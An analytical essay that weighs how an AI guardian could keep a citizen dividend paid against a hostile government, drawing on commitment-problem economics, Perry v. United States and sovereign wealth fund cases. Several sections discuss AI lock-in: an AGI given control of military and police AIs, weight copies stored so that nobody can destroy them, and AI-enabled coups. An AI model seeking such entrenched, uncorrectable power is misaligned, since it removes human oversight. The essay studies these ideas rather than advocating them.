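# What power an AI guardian would need to bind a government

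## Why a promised dividend needs an enforcer

A permanent dividend is a regular, equal cash payment that a state promises to every resident, with no end date. Politicians have begun to propose such payments in response to automation. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announces one such bill, dated June 2026. In a society where machines do nearly all the work and almost nobody earns a wage, the dividend would be most people's only income. A worker who loses a state benefit can look for more hours, and workers together can strike. Residents without wages can do neither, and a government that doesn't need their labour risks less by ignoring them.

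Suppose, then, that the founders of such a society appoint an AI system, the guardian, to keep the dividend paid whatever the government wants. Its opponent is a hostile government, meaning one that openly refuses to pay, seizes the assets behind the dividend or blocks its delivery. "Hostile" is not a moral judgment here, since a party that won a fair election on a promise to spend the money on hospitals instead would still count. Even if the guardian works exactly as its designers intended, it needs some means of keeping the dividend paid against such a government.

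### Promises that later governments gain by breaking

People doubt a promise made today because whoever holds power later can gain by breaking it. Economists call this the commitment problem, and the standard treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a policy "consistent" if in every period it is the best choice available, given what people have already done and assuming that future policymakers will choose in the same way. They find that a consistent policy usually leaves society worse off than a policy fixed in advance.

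Two periods are enough to see why. Let π₂ be the government's policy in the second period, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and S the welfare of society. People choose x₁ with an eye to the π₂ they expect. A government that could fix π₂ beforehand would count this influence on x₁. A government that chooses π₂ when the time comes treats x₁ as history, and so leaves one term out of its calculation:

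(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much expected policy changes earlier behaviour, and the second is how much that earlier behaviour matters to welfare. The two plans coincide only if one of these factors is zero. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. The government can announce that it will never pay for levees. But once houses stand there, building levees is the best response, and people build on the plain because they can foresee this.

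This problem can arise even when nobody is foolish or malicious. Kydland and Prescott say it is "not due to myopia", and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it was that they could derive it for a society of identical households, with no greedy despot and no conflict of interest. The dividend would therefore be in some doubt even under a friendly government. A hostile one, which may well want different things from the residents, is a harder case.

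The version of this problem closest to a dividend fund concerns taxes on capital. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, describes a government that must raise a fixed sum from taxes on capital income and labour income. If the government can commit to both rates in advance, it sets the capital rate lower the more a high rate would discourage saving. Once people have saved, a high rate can no longer reduce that saving, so the government's best choice is to take all the income from capital before taxing labour. Savers foresee the 100 percent rate and save nothing. The whole sum must then come from the tax on labour, and everyone is worse off than under the plan that the government could not commit to.

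A dividend fund is capital that somebody has already accumulated, so seizing it cannot discourage that accumulation. The temptation to seize it is presumably stronger in a society without wages than in the model, because labor income, the other tax base, has mostly gone. Kydland and Prescott remark that a majority of workers might rationally adopt a constitution that limits their own power to expropriate capitalists, since secure savers invest more and investment raises wages. Without wages, this reason for restraint is weaker, though a government that hopes for new private investment would still have some reason to look trustworthy.

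They proposed rules that are simple, so that any departure is obvious, and slow to change. For example, they suggested that Congress could legislate fiscal and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. An equal cash payment is a simple rule, and every resident would notice a missing payment. The delay offers less protection, because a legislature that can impose a waiting period can usually repeal it. Later work favoured delegation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the economist Kenneth Rogoff with showing in 1985 that a society can do better by delegating monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The guardian is an extreme version of this idea, a delegate that puts payment above everything else.

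But a delegate lasts only as long as the government tolerates it. In *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Oren Perez describes the bodies that hold Britain and New Zealand to their climate targets. He notes that a government could weaken either body by passing ordinary legislation, cutting its budget or declining to appoint members. The political damage a government would suffer for doing so protects them. Perez doesn't consider constitutional entrenchment foolproof either. A dividend that relied on such arrangements might survive many governments, but only those that wanted to avoid the political damage of ending it.

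### Weingast's dilemma

Ordinary property owners have an enforcer. A landlord whose tenant won't pay can go to court, and the police can enforce the court's order. According to a text from the Hoover Institution, whoever enforces property rights must be able to force people to comply, so in practice the enforcer is the government, and a government that strong can also abrogate those rights for its own benefit. The political scientist Barry Weingast gave the problem its best-known form, that a state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it, and the problem is often named after him. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) looks for a solution in institutions that credibly commit the state to honour economic and political rights, and finds the main one in the federalism of England and the United States.

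The courts and police that would protect the dividend fund from a thief ultimately answer to the government, which is what the fund needs protection from. If the guardian's only power is the right to call on them, it will lose that power just when it needs it. The guardian therefore needs some power over the government that does not depend on the government's consent. But anything with such power could in principle abuse it, so the same dilemma then applies to the guardian.

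### When a guarantee binds

How strong the hold must be is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let B be the government's gain from breaking the guarantee, L the loss that the enforcer can impose in return, and p the chance that the enforcer can and will impose it. A government that keeps its promise gains nothing and loses nothing. A government that breaks it gains B and must expect to lose p × L. Breaking the promise therefore pays whenever B is larger than p × L, and the guarantee binds when

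p × L > B.

The symbol p covers both ability and will. If there is an 80 percent chance that the guardian could still act after a confrontation begins, and a 50 percent chance that it would go through with the penalty if it could, p is 0.4. Since the government moves first, it can lower p by disabling the guardian before missing a payment. Deterrence depends on the government's own estimates, so a penalty it doesn't know about won't deter it. L includes only losses felt by the people making the decision. A penalty that falls on the residents may matter little to a government that was already prepared to stop their income. The formula also assumes that the government calculates and values a gamble at its average outcome, which not every government does. A regime that expects to fall anyway may not be deterred, however large L is.

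Suppose a country of 10 million residents pays each of them $10,000 a year. The dividend totals $100bn, a tenth of the country's $1tn GDP. The money comes from a $2.5tn fund that pays out 4 percent of its value each year.

The size of B depends on how much of the money the government can take. If it can only stop the payments, the money stays with the fund's custodian (whoever holds legal title to the assets, or practical control of them) and the government gains no cash. B is then some political advantage, such as making residents more dependent on its favour. If the government can divert the payments into its own budget, it gains $100bn a year, or $400bn over a four-year term. If it can seize the fund, it gains $2.5tn at once, which is 25 years of dividends and two and a half times the country's GDP.

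With p at one half, L must be more than twice B. Deterring a four-year diversion would therefore take a threatened loss of over $800bn. Deterring seizure would take over $5tn, five years of the country's entire output, and it is hard to think of a fine or trade sanction that large. The $2.5tn gain from seizure is a ceiling, since a government that dumps seized assets on the market, or cannot reach half of them, will collect far less. But even a fifth of the stated value would be $500bn, more than a full term of diverted payments.

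A government's time horizon changes these figures a good deal. Suppose the government values next year's money at δ times this year's, where δ reflects both interest and the chance that the government will still be in office to spend it. Diverting $100bn a year, starting now, is worth 100/(1 − δ) billion dollars to the government, but a seized fund is worth its full price today whatever δ is.

| Weight on next year's money (δ) | Worth of diverting the payments | Worth of seizing the fund |
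|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (secure government) | $2,000bn | $2,500bn |
| 0.85 | $667bn | $2,500bn |
| 0.70 (government that may soon fall) | $333bn | $2,500bn |

A government certain to rule forever, with a discount rate of 4 percent, would be nearly indifferent between seizing the fund and diverting its payouts, because the fund's price is the present value of those payouts. The less likely a government is to stay in power, the more it prefers the lump sum. In the bottom row of the table, seizure is worth seven and a half times as much as diversion.

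A short horizon also weakens slow penalties. If the loss arrives n years after the breach, the condition becomes p × L × δⁿ > B. If the penalty takes five years, as one imposed through the courts might, a secure government with a δ of 0.95 still counts 77 percent of the loss, while an insecure one with a δ of 0.70 counts only 17 percent. With p at one half, the loss needed to deter seizure rises from about $6.5tn for the secure government to about $30tn for the insecure one. The threat of later punishment therefore works worst on the government most likely to seize the fund. It seems far more promising to shrink B, by keeping the fund where the government cannot reach it, than to look for an L of that size.

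### The step called "empower"

The fullest recipe for an AI that upholds a rule against later rulers comes from the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He imagines a dominant power, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any task as well as a person can), that wants to make a constitution last indefinitely. It takes four steps:

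1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has enforcement of it as its goal.
2. Empower that AGI to enforce the constitution.
3. Store copies of its neural weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, in many places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AIs in charge of compliance have not drifted from their first goals as they learned.

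MacAskill likens the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a shorter version for the research group Forethought, adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive. That addition matters because, without a means of imposing their reading, the ghosts could only comment, however authoritative the reading was.

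Of the four steps, only the second can supply the L in the binding condition, the loss that the guardian can impose. Alignment and the periodic checks make the guardian more likely to act, and the stored copies make it more likely to survive to act. But a perfectly loyal guardian with a thousand hidden copies and control over nothing can impose no loss, so p times L is zero however high p is. MacAskill gives the second step two possible meanings. The AGI might literally run the country, or the builders might design all military and law-enforcement AIs and robots to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and watch for and stop any attempt to build forces with other loyalties. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) similarly argues that institutions could last millions of years, provided that the world's leading powers give them the means to defend themselves.

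Under both of MacAskill's readings, the guardian controls the country's armed force, which is a lot of power to secure a monthly payment. A dividend is much narrower than a constitution, so a guardian might get by with less. It could have custodial control, holding the assets or the channel through which the money reaches residents, which works mainly by keeping B small. It could have monetary control, issuing the currency in which it pays the dividend, so that a government that wanted to stop it would have to persuade people to use some other money. Or it could have coercive control, based on force or the threat of force, which is the most direct way to a large L and the kind of control MacAskill describes.

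## Whether rulings alone can bind a government

Before giving a guardian the money, the currency or an army, the founders could try giving it only the power to rule, publicly and with reasons, that the government has broken its promise. The guardian would then be something like a constitutional court. If rulings were enough to bind the government, nobody would have to give an AI much power.

Alexander Hamilton (1788) writes in *The Federalist 78* that the executive commands force and the legislature controls public money, while the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depend on the executive even to carry out their judgments. Hamilton was defending the courts and found this weakness reassuring, because he thought judges could threaten liberty only if they joined forces with another branch. The same reasoning favours a guardian that can only issue rulings, since it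 could do little damage if its designers had made a mistake.

Hamilton's remedy for the judiciary's weakness was permanent tenure, which protects a judge's independence but doesn't make anyone obey the judge. He also admitted that judges would need unusual fortitude to defend the constitution when a majority of the community wanted to breach it. An AI might find this easier because it has no career or neighbours to worry about. But fortitude only helps a judge issue the ruling, which imposes no loss by itself. The loss L in the binding condition, p × L > B, has to come from somebody who acts on the ruling.

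### A breach without a remedy

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Perry v. United States* (1935) is close to an extreme example of a ruling against a government that led to no payment. John Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty bond, which the US government had sold during the First World War. The bond promised payment in gold coin "of the present standard of value", a gold clause that protected lenders against a fall in the dollar's value. In 1933 the government began taking the dollar off gold, and Congress cancelled all gold clauses, including those in its own bonds. In January 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cut the gold content of the dollar from 25.8 grains to 15 5/21. When Perry presented his bond that May, he asked for the old weight of gold or its equivalent in new dollars, 10,000 × 25.8 ÷ 15 5/21 = $16,931.25. The Treasury offered him $10,000 in ordinary currency.

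The government argued that earlier Congresses could not restrict a later Congress's power over money, which is roughly the commitment problem stated as constitutional doctrine. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes rejected this argument in the Court's opinion, writing that if Congress could withdraw its pledge at will, the pledge would have "no other sanction than the pleasure and convenience of the pledgor". He concluded that Congress had exceeded its powers when it cancelled the gold clause in the government's own bonds.

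Perry still won nothing. Hughes called damages "a distinct question" and reasoned that someone who sues for breach of contract can recover only what he actually lost. Congress had lawfully withdrawn gold coin from circulation and restricted its export, so Perry could not have sold gold coins abroad even if the Treasury had paid him in them. They were worth to him only what they would buy as money inside the United States, where every dollar now bought the same as any other. Since Perry had not shown any loss of buying power, the extra $6,931.25 would be "an unjustified enrichment". He couldn't get even a token sum, because the Court of Claims, where he had sued, had no authority to hear a case for nominal damages.

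The economic reasoning had some basis, since prices had fallen a long way. The government's lawyers calculated that the sum Perry wanted would buy 2.87 times as much in 1934 as $10,000 had bought in 1918. But the breach was harmless in law because the government itself controlled gold. A government that stopped paying a dividend could try something similar, for example by handing out free food and housing and then arguing that residents had lost nothing.

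Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, who agreed with the result, said that telling Perry he had an inviolable right would not help him when the Court was denying him any remedy. He added that the government could end such suits by withdrawing its consent to them. Four months later, in *Message to Congress on Gold Clauses in Government Bonds*, Roosevelt (1935) asked Congress to withdraw that consent, arguing that permission to sue the government is "an act of grace".

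The decision meant that the government never had to choose whether to obey an expensive ruling. About $12bn of bonds with gold clauses were still outstanding, so an extra 69 cents on the dollar would have come to more than $8bn. On 10 January 1935, the day that argument in Perry's case began, Roosevelt met Treasury officials at the White House. The Jackson List's *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court* (2025) draws on the recollections of one of them, Robert Jackson, who later became a Supreme Court justice. By Jackson's account, Roosevelt said that he could not accept an adverse decision, and the group discussed enlarging the Court to change its majority. Jackson also wrote that outright defiance was possible, but he did not say who raised it or how seriously. The planning seems to have gone beyond that evening's discussion, since the Press Association's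 *Roosevelt's Victory*, a cable sent on the day of the ruling, describes the president and his aides gleefully scrapping "elaborate plans for counter-action".

The justices split five to four. Justice James McReynolds, for the dissenters, called the result confiscation and repudiation of national obligations. The opinion doesn't show whether the majority denied Perry a remedy partly because they expected defiance, but judges who doubt they can enforce an expensive order have a reason not to issue it. Designers could build a guardian without that caution, but in 1935 it would probably have faced Roosevelt's counter-plans.

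### Why governments obey courts at all

But many governments do obey their courts, even when doing so is against their interests. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, argues that calling courts the enforcers of a constitution doesn't explain why "people with money and guns", in a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, submit to people with gavels. He proposes that constitutional arrangements last when enough powerful people would lose by overturning them.

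The classic example is England after the revolution of 1688, which Douglass North and Barry Weingast analysed in 1989. Andy Hall's *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) summarises their account. Before 1688 the Crown often manipulated or broke the terms of its loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. Afterwards, major changes to taxes or loan terms needed Parliament's assent. The settlement was "self-enforcing", meaning that the main parties had reasons to keep it once it was made. Parliament had committed to funding the state, and the Crown faced a credible threat of removal.

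If North and Weingast are right, institutions can bind a sovereign and even leave it better off. But their English example gives less support to the idea that rulings alone can do this. Parliament controlled taxation and had just helped to replace a king. The lenders' rights depended on Parliament's power to hurt the Crown badly, and a guardian that only issues rulings has no such power.

A dividend might still gain powerful defenders. Levinson points out that programs such as Social Security, the US public pension system, create groups with a stake in keeping them, and a dividend would create a group that includes every resident. People also invest in learning to work within existing arrangements, which makes those arrangements harder to abandon over time. Parties that expect to alternate in power may both protect an independent court, since each will want one when it is in opposition. Josh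 Chafetz's reply to Levinson, *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, adds that, apart from material interest, people may feel morally obliged to accept what their community has decided.

These supports can fail. Levinson recalls that the defeated Federalists tried to entrench themselves in the judiciary before Thomas Jefferson became president in 1801. But they no longer had the votes in the new Congress, which repealed their Judiciary Act, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into compliance.

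### Rulings as signals

Weingast's later work suggests how a court could help restrain a government without any force of its own. Levinson cites a 1997 article by Weingast for the idea that elections give the public common information about a government's conduct, and a focal point for rebellion if officials ignore the result. A focal point is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. A public ruling could also be a focal point, by giving people who are already angry a signal to act together.

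Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, model this formally, with no police and no state. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can sometimes cut costs at the expense of one of them. A boycott by one buyer doesn't deter the seller, but a boycott by both does. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, so neither can tell when the other expects support. The solution is an institution whose only power is to publicly classify conduct as wrongful or acceptable.

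In the model, a buyer gives up a useful purchase to punish a wrong done to the other buyer because joining the boycott preserves its own future protection. A buyer who sits out reveals that the institution's classifications no longer suit that buyer. The other buyer and the seller then conclude that joint boycotts are finished, and the seller goes back to cheating both buyers. The incentive to join works only if the classifications are public and stable enough to predict, and agree often enough with each buyer's own sense of having been wronged. Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order can sustain itself, but leave open how it would arise.

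A smaller game makes the effect of a ruling easier to see. Suppose the government quietly pays less than it promised and blames a change in how it measures inflation. Two groups of residents, north and south, must each choose either to comply or to refuse cooperation by striking and withholding taxes. If both refuse, the government backs down, and each group recovers money worth 5 but loses 1 by refusing. A group that refuses alone recovers nothing and loses 6 through arrests and lost pay. In each cell, north's payoff comes first.

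| | South refuses | South complies |
|---|---|---|
| North refuses | 4, 4 | −6, 0 |
| North complies | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

Joint refusal and joint compliance are both stable, because a group that switches alone does worse. Let q be north's estimate of the chance that south will refuse. North does better by refusing if 4q − 6(1 − q) > 0, or q > 0.6.

Suppose both groups have noticed the shortfall, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other has noticed and will refuse. Refusing is then worth 4 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.5 = −1, so both groups comply, although both know that the government has cheated them. Now the guardian rules in public that the payment was short. North knows that south has heard the ruling, and that south knows north has heard it. If this raises q to 0.9, refusing is worth 3 and both groups refuse, even though the payoffs in the table are the same.

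The ruling makes joint refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each group expects the other to ignore the ruling, q stays low and both are right to comply, so a guardian with no record of successful rulings would have little power at first. The government can also increase the penalty for refusing alone. If a group that refuses alone loses 36 instead of 6, q must be above 0.9. Rulings help most when the breach is disguised. If a hostile government openly stops paying, every resident knows it, and the guardian can add little beyond a date and a common demand.

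### When refusal no longer hurts

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers can deter the seller by jointly refusing to buy, because the seller needs their money. Governments have also needed people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, but a government in a society without wages mostly no longer needs them.

Take again the country with a GDP of $1tn and an annual dividend of $100bn. Suppose that the government collects 40 percent of what residents produce, that a general refusal to work stops all of this production until the dividend is paid, and that a ruling has a 50 percent chance of setting off the refusal. If residents produce $600bn a year, a government that diverts the dividend gains $100bn a year and expects to lose 0.5 × 0.4 × 600 = $120bn, so the promise binds, though only just. If machines have taken over most production and residents produce $50bn, the expected loss is $10bn.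 Even if the ruling were certain to set off the refusal, the government would lose only $20bn, a fifth of what it gains. Residents couldn't do much as consumers either, since the money they would refuse to spend is the dividend that the government has already stopped.

A government that breaks its promise also needs people to carry out its decision. In the past, officials could delay and soldiers could refuse to clear protesters from a square. Researchers in AI governance worry about two ways of losing this check. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do work that plotters would once have needed many willing people to do. Gradual disempowerment requires no plot. AI replaces people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers because it is cheaper or better, and governments slowly lose their practical reasons to listen to the public. In either case, people would still hear the guardian's rulings but would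 have lost the leverage to make the government follow them.

Residents would probably keep some leverage. The data centres might still depend on a few hundred engineers, people without jobs could still block roads, and residents would still have votes. But Levinson argues that the powerful respect elections they have lost partly because they fear revolution or civil war, and a government whose soldiers are machines would presumably fear these less.

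### Officials that refuse unlawful orders

One reply is that AI agents could refuse unlawful orders in place of people. Law-following AI is a proposal to build AI agents that obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. Suppose the treasury, the banks and the police all ran on such agents. If the guardian ruled that stopping the dividend was unlawful, the treasury's agents would refuse to stop it. This could work better than human refusal because the agents would all receive the ruling at the same moment and would have no wages to lose or families to protect. The −6 in the table would therefore nearly disappear.

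Companies have already written a version of this idea into their instructions for AI. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude. As Hall describes it, Anthropic instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power. Hall admires the document but argues that it is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and could retrain Claude at any time to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. He wants an outside enforcer whom the company cannot dismiss and whose terms it cannot rewrite alone.

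His objection also applies to a government that controls the training of its own AI officials. It would retrain them before missing the payment. Retraining might also be easier than winning over a human civil service, because a government has to persuade or replace people one by one, while thousands of AI officials may be copies of a single model. Neutral inspectors could check the officials before they start work, but a hostile government could expel the inspectors, so the protection would depend on whoever could prevent the expulsion.

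Even if nobody tampers with the agents, a hostile government with a majority can repeal the dividend, and agents that follow the law will then follow the repeal. To prevent this, their designers would have to make them treat the dividend as beyond the reach of ordinary legislation and accept the guardian's rulings on what that means. The guardian would then have much more than the power to judge, because every AI police officer and treasury clerk would act on its rulings. This is very close to MacAskill's proposal that military and law-enforcement AIs should consult the AI that guards the constitution. Hamilton's reason for trusting courts, that they hold neither the sword nor the purse, would no longer apply.

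### Where rulings would be enough

A guardian that only issues rulings can therefore keep the dividend paid if other people supply both p and L. Some group, whether taxpayers, officials, voters or lenders, must be able to make the government lose more by refusing to cooperate than it gains from the breach. Members of the group must broadly agree with the guardian about what counts as a breach, and each must expect the others to act. The government must also be unable to silence the guardian, or replace the people who would refuse, before it stops paying. A half-automated democracy whose government trims the dividend by manipulating an inflation index might well meet all these conditions.

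The guardian fails if any one of these conditions is missing. If a majority has voted to spend the money on hospitals, people won't want to act on a ruling against it. If the government can change the law so that residents have no legal loss, as the US government did with Perry's gold, residents may win the ruling and receive nothing. And if machines loyal to the government do the work, fund the state and guard the streets, the government can ignore the guardian's rulings.

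## National wealth funds and the governments that own them

A guardian that managed the dividend's money would seem much harder to ignore than one that only issued rulings. Many governments already keep public savings under a separate manager in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned pools of investments, often built up from oil revenue. *The demise of sovereign wealth funds* (Di Bonaventura Altuve, 2024) puts their combined assets at about $4tn in 2009 and $9tn in 2020, and describes them as government-controlled institutions with no explicit liabilities. Residents have no legal claim on a typical fund of the kind a bondholder has on a borrower, even if politicians always describe the money as theirs.

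### Who can release the money

The state usually owns the assets, either directly or through a central bank or public corporation that it created and could abolish. The fund's manager chooses investments and carries out orders. How well the money is protected depends mostly on who can give those orders and how hard it is to change the rules about them.

| Fund | Who runs it | Who can order money out | Who can change the rules |
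|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan's SOFAZ | A separate legal entity whose head answers to the president | In practice, the president | The president |
| Venezuela's FONDEN | A separate legal entity under the president | The president | The president |
| Ireland's pension reserve, as founded | A commission | Nobody before 2025 | Parliament, by ordinary law |
| Norway's oil fund | The central bank | Parliament | Parliament, by ordinary law |
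| Alaska's fund, earnings | A public corporation | The legislature, subject to the governor's veto | The legislature can change the dividend formula by ordinary law |
| Alaska's fund, principal | The same corporation | Nobody | Two-thirds of each house of the legislature, then a majority of voters |

Only for Alaska's principal does anybody outside the government, namely the voters, have to agree before the rules can change.

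### Why governments empty their funds

Di Bonaventura Altuve studied why some funds were depleted while others lasted, using data from almost 40 countries up to 2019. He counts a country's fund as exhausted if its assets fell by more than half from their peak, recovered less than a fifth of the loss and then stayed low. He adds up all the funds a country has, so Colombia, which ran down one fund and then built a bigger one, doesn't count as exhausted. The clear cases of exhaustion include Ecuador, Papua New Guinea and Chad, whose oil revenue passed through an account in London.

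The economic explanation is that a government in recession or deficit spends its savings. The study cites Carpantier and Vermeulen, who blame failures partly on high debt and badly timed budgets. The political explanation is that a ruler who fears a coup, a general strike or a lost election doesn't expect to be around to benefit from long-term savings, and so spends them on staying in power. Such a ruler's government is the insecure one with a low δ in the earlier arithmetic.

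To test the two explanations, Di Bonaventura Altuve used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for comparing a few dozen cases without estimating how much one variable raises another. He scored how far each country belonged to three categories: countries that exhausted their funds, politically unstable countries and countries in economic crisis. Each score was one of seven evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a country that could equally well be in or out of the category.

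If instability is necessary for exhaustion, each country's instability score should be at least as high as its exhaustion score. If instability is sufficient, the exhaustion score should be at least as high as the instability score. For each test, the study reports the share of countries that pass and compares it with a benchmark of 80 percent, which stands for "almost always".

On the raw scores, neither instability nor economic crisis passed the test for necessity. Di Bonaventura Altuve then allowed for scoring errors by ignoring gaps of a single step, so that a country with 0.33 for instability and 0.5 for exhaustion no longer counted as a violation. With this allowance, the share for instability was 0.92, significant at the 0.04 level, meaning that a share this high would turn up about four times in a hundred if the true share were only 0.8. Economic crisis was only "more or less" necessary.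 Instability passed the sufficiency test with or without an economic crisis, so he concludes that instability by itself is almost always sufficient.

Some country cases are more persuasive than the scores. Angola went through six recessions between 2012 and 2019, and its public debt rose from 30 percent of GDP to over 100 percent, but it did not exhaust its fund. Bolivia, Gabon, Mongolia and Nigeria lost most or all of theirs while their economies were booming or at least fairly well managed.

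The study then compares Venezuela with Azerbaijan. Both depend on oil and gas, both set up their first fund in the late 1990s, and in both the president controlled the money. Venezuela's first fund, FIEM, was set up in 1998 and was meant to cushion falls in the oil price and save for the future. Hugo Chávez, who won the presidency that year, soon changed its rules to give himself more discretion. He spent heavily from it to placate the public during the coup attempt and mass protests of 2002, and its assets fell from over $6bn in 2001 to $0.7bn in 2003. In 2005 he created FONDEN, which spent on projects at home and, according to the study, bought the support of voters and the military. An estimated $140bn had passed through it by 2014. Its balance peaked at $20bn in 2012 and fell to between $1bn and $3bn two years later, under Chávez's successor Nicolás Maduro.

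Azerbaijan's SOFAZ grew from $0.5bn in 2001 to $43.3bn in 2019. Its only decline was 11 percent, during the oil price collapse of 2014–16. Ilham Aliyev took over the presidency from his father in 2003, put down the protests that followed the elections of 2003 and 2005, and faced little serious opposition afterward. Since SOFAZ had no better legal protection than the Venezuelan funds, the study credits its survival to Aliyev's confidence that he would stay in power. SOFAZ sends large sums to the government's budget. A ruler who is secure because he represses the opposition therefore has reason to keep the fund, but no obvious reason to pay citizens a dividend from it.

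The study's "almost always" deserves some caution. The same researcher scored both instability and exhaustion, and he almost certainly knew which funds had failed. The one-step allowance is also generous, because any country whose two scores are within a step of each other passes both tests. Some countries, including Turkey, had some instability or economic trouble but no exhaustion at all. They are the most likely to contradict the claim that instability is sufficient, but Di Bonaventura Altuve leaves them for later work. FONDEN is also an awkward example of exhaustion, since its purpose was to spend money. The study is still decent evidence that frightened rulers drain funds, even in good economic times.

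Di Bonaventura Altuve doesn't test whether better legal design would have stopped them, but names this as a question for further research. That question is more important for a guardian, and the experience of two stable democracies bears on it more directly.

### Ireland's pension reserve

Ireland set up its National Pensions Reserve Fund solely to meet as much as possible of the cost of state pensions from 2025 until at least 2055, according to the Irish Statute Book's *National Pensions Reserve Fund Act, 2000* (2000). The government had to pay in 1 percent of gross national product every year. A commission controlled the fund, and a clause reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation barred any payment from it to the Exchequer, the state's main account, before 2025. On paper, this was a strong safeguard against politicians who wanted the money early.

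In September 2008 the government guaranteed the liabilities of Ireland's largest banks, which were close to collapse. By February 2009 it had agreed to use the pension reserve to put €3.5bn into each of two of them, Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks. It obtained the legal authority to do so only in March, after it had announced the plan (Kelly 2021). The authority came from a new Act, which let the finance minister direct the commission to invest in a listed bank. The minister later told parliament that he gave the first direction on 30 March and the second on 12 May (Oireachtas 2010). Of the €7bn, €4bn was already in the fund and €3bn came from contributions that the state paid in early (Oireachtas 2009).

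The ban on payments to the Exchequer did not prevent the fund from buying preference shares, because a share purchase is legally an investment. In May 2010 the government could still assure the Oireachtas that "No withdrawals have been made from the Fund".

The Irish Statute Book's *Credit Institutions (Stabilisation) Act 2010* then removed the word "listed", so that the minister could also direct money into banks without a stock market listing. A later version of the founding clause, Better Regulation's *Establishment of National Pensions Reserve Fund*, gives the fund three purposes, with directed investments first, payments to the Exchequer second and pensions third. In 2011 another €10bn went into the banks as part of Ireland's rescue programme with the EU and the International Monetary Fund.

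NTMA's *National Pensions Reserve Fund*, an account by the state agency that managed the money, puts the total invested in the banks at €20.7bn. By the end of 2013 those investments had returned or were worth €15.4bn, a loss of 26 percent. The whole fund stood at €19.9bn, but €13.1bn of that was the portfolio the minister had directed, mostly shares in a bank that the state now almost entirely owned. NTMA's *Ireland Strategic Investment Fund* records that in December 2014 the assets passed to a new body, the Ireland Strategic Investment Fund, with a mandate to support economic activity and jobs in Ireland. This ended the pension reserve more than ten years before it was due to pay its first pension.

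The minister acted after consulting the central bank's governor, and letting the banks fail might have cost future pensioners more. But a government that wants a fund's money will usually have a reason that sounds good at the time. The Irish government got what it needed by changing what the fund owned. The fund's total value didn't fall by half, so Di Bonaventura Altuve's measure would probably miss Ireland. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, put the value at €24.4bn in 2011, not very far above the figure for 2013.

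### Alaska's dividend

Alaska comes closest to a real test of the promise in this scenario, because its fund pays a regular and equal cash dividend to nearly every resident. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's decision in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1976 that put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue into a Permanent Fund. The amendment allowed the state to use the principal only for income-producing investments and required the income to go to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law".

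The legislature first tried to pay dividends that rose with length of residency, which the US Supreme Court struck down. The first equal payments, of $1,000 each, went out in 1982. The formula that settled in works as follows:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21 percent of the total, which is roughly one average year's income.
2. Move half of that amount from the earnings reserve, where the fund's income collects, to a dividend account in the state treasury.
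3. Divide the money in the dividend account by the number of eligible residents.

For instance, if the fund earned $4bn a year for five years, step 1 would give $4.2bn and step 2 $2.1bn. Dividing the $2.1bn among 600,000 people would give each person $3,500.

For more than three decades the dividend followed the formula, but every year the legislature also appropriated the money for the transfer in step 2, apparently in case the constitution required it. In May 2016 it appropriated an estimated $1.362bn. Facing a fiscal crisis, Governor Bill Walker used his power to reduce single items in the budget and cut the sum to $695.65m. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority, but it met in July and didn't hold a vote. Residents each got $1,022 instead of more than $2,000.

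Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" had allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, with no yearly appropriation for a governor to veto. Alaska's constitution forbids dedicating state revenue to a special purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature to set its own priorities. The 1976 amendment had made an exception, but the court unanimously held that it covered only money going into the fund, not money coming out. The judges found almost no sign that anyone in 1976 had intended such a large change to the budget system. Until voters amend the constitution again, they wrote, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". Wielechowski told the Juneau Empire, in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, that governors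 and legislatures could now ignore a formula written as a legal duty.

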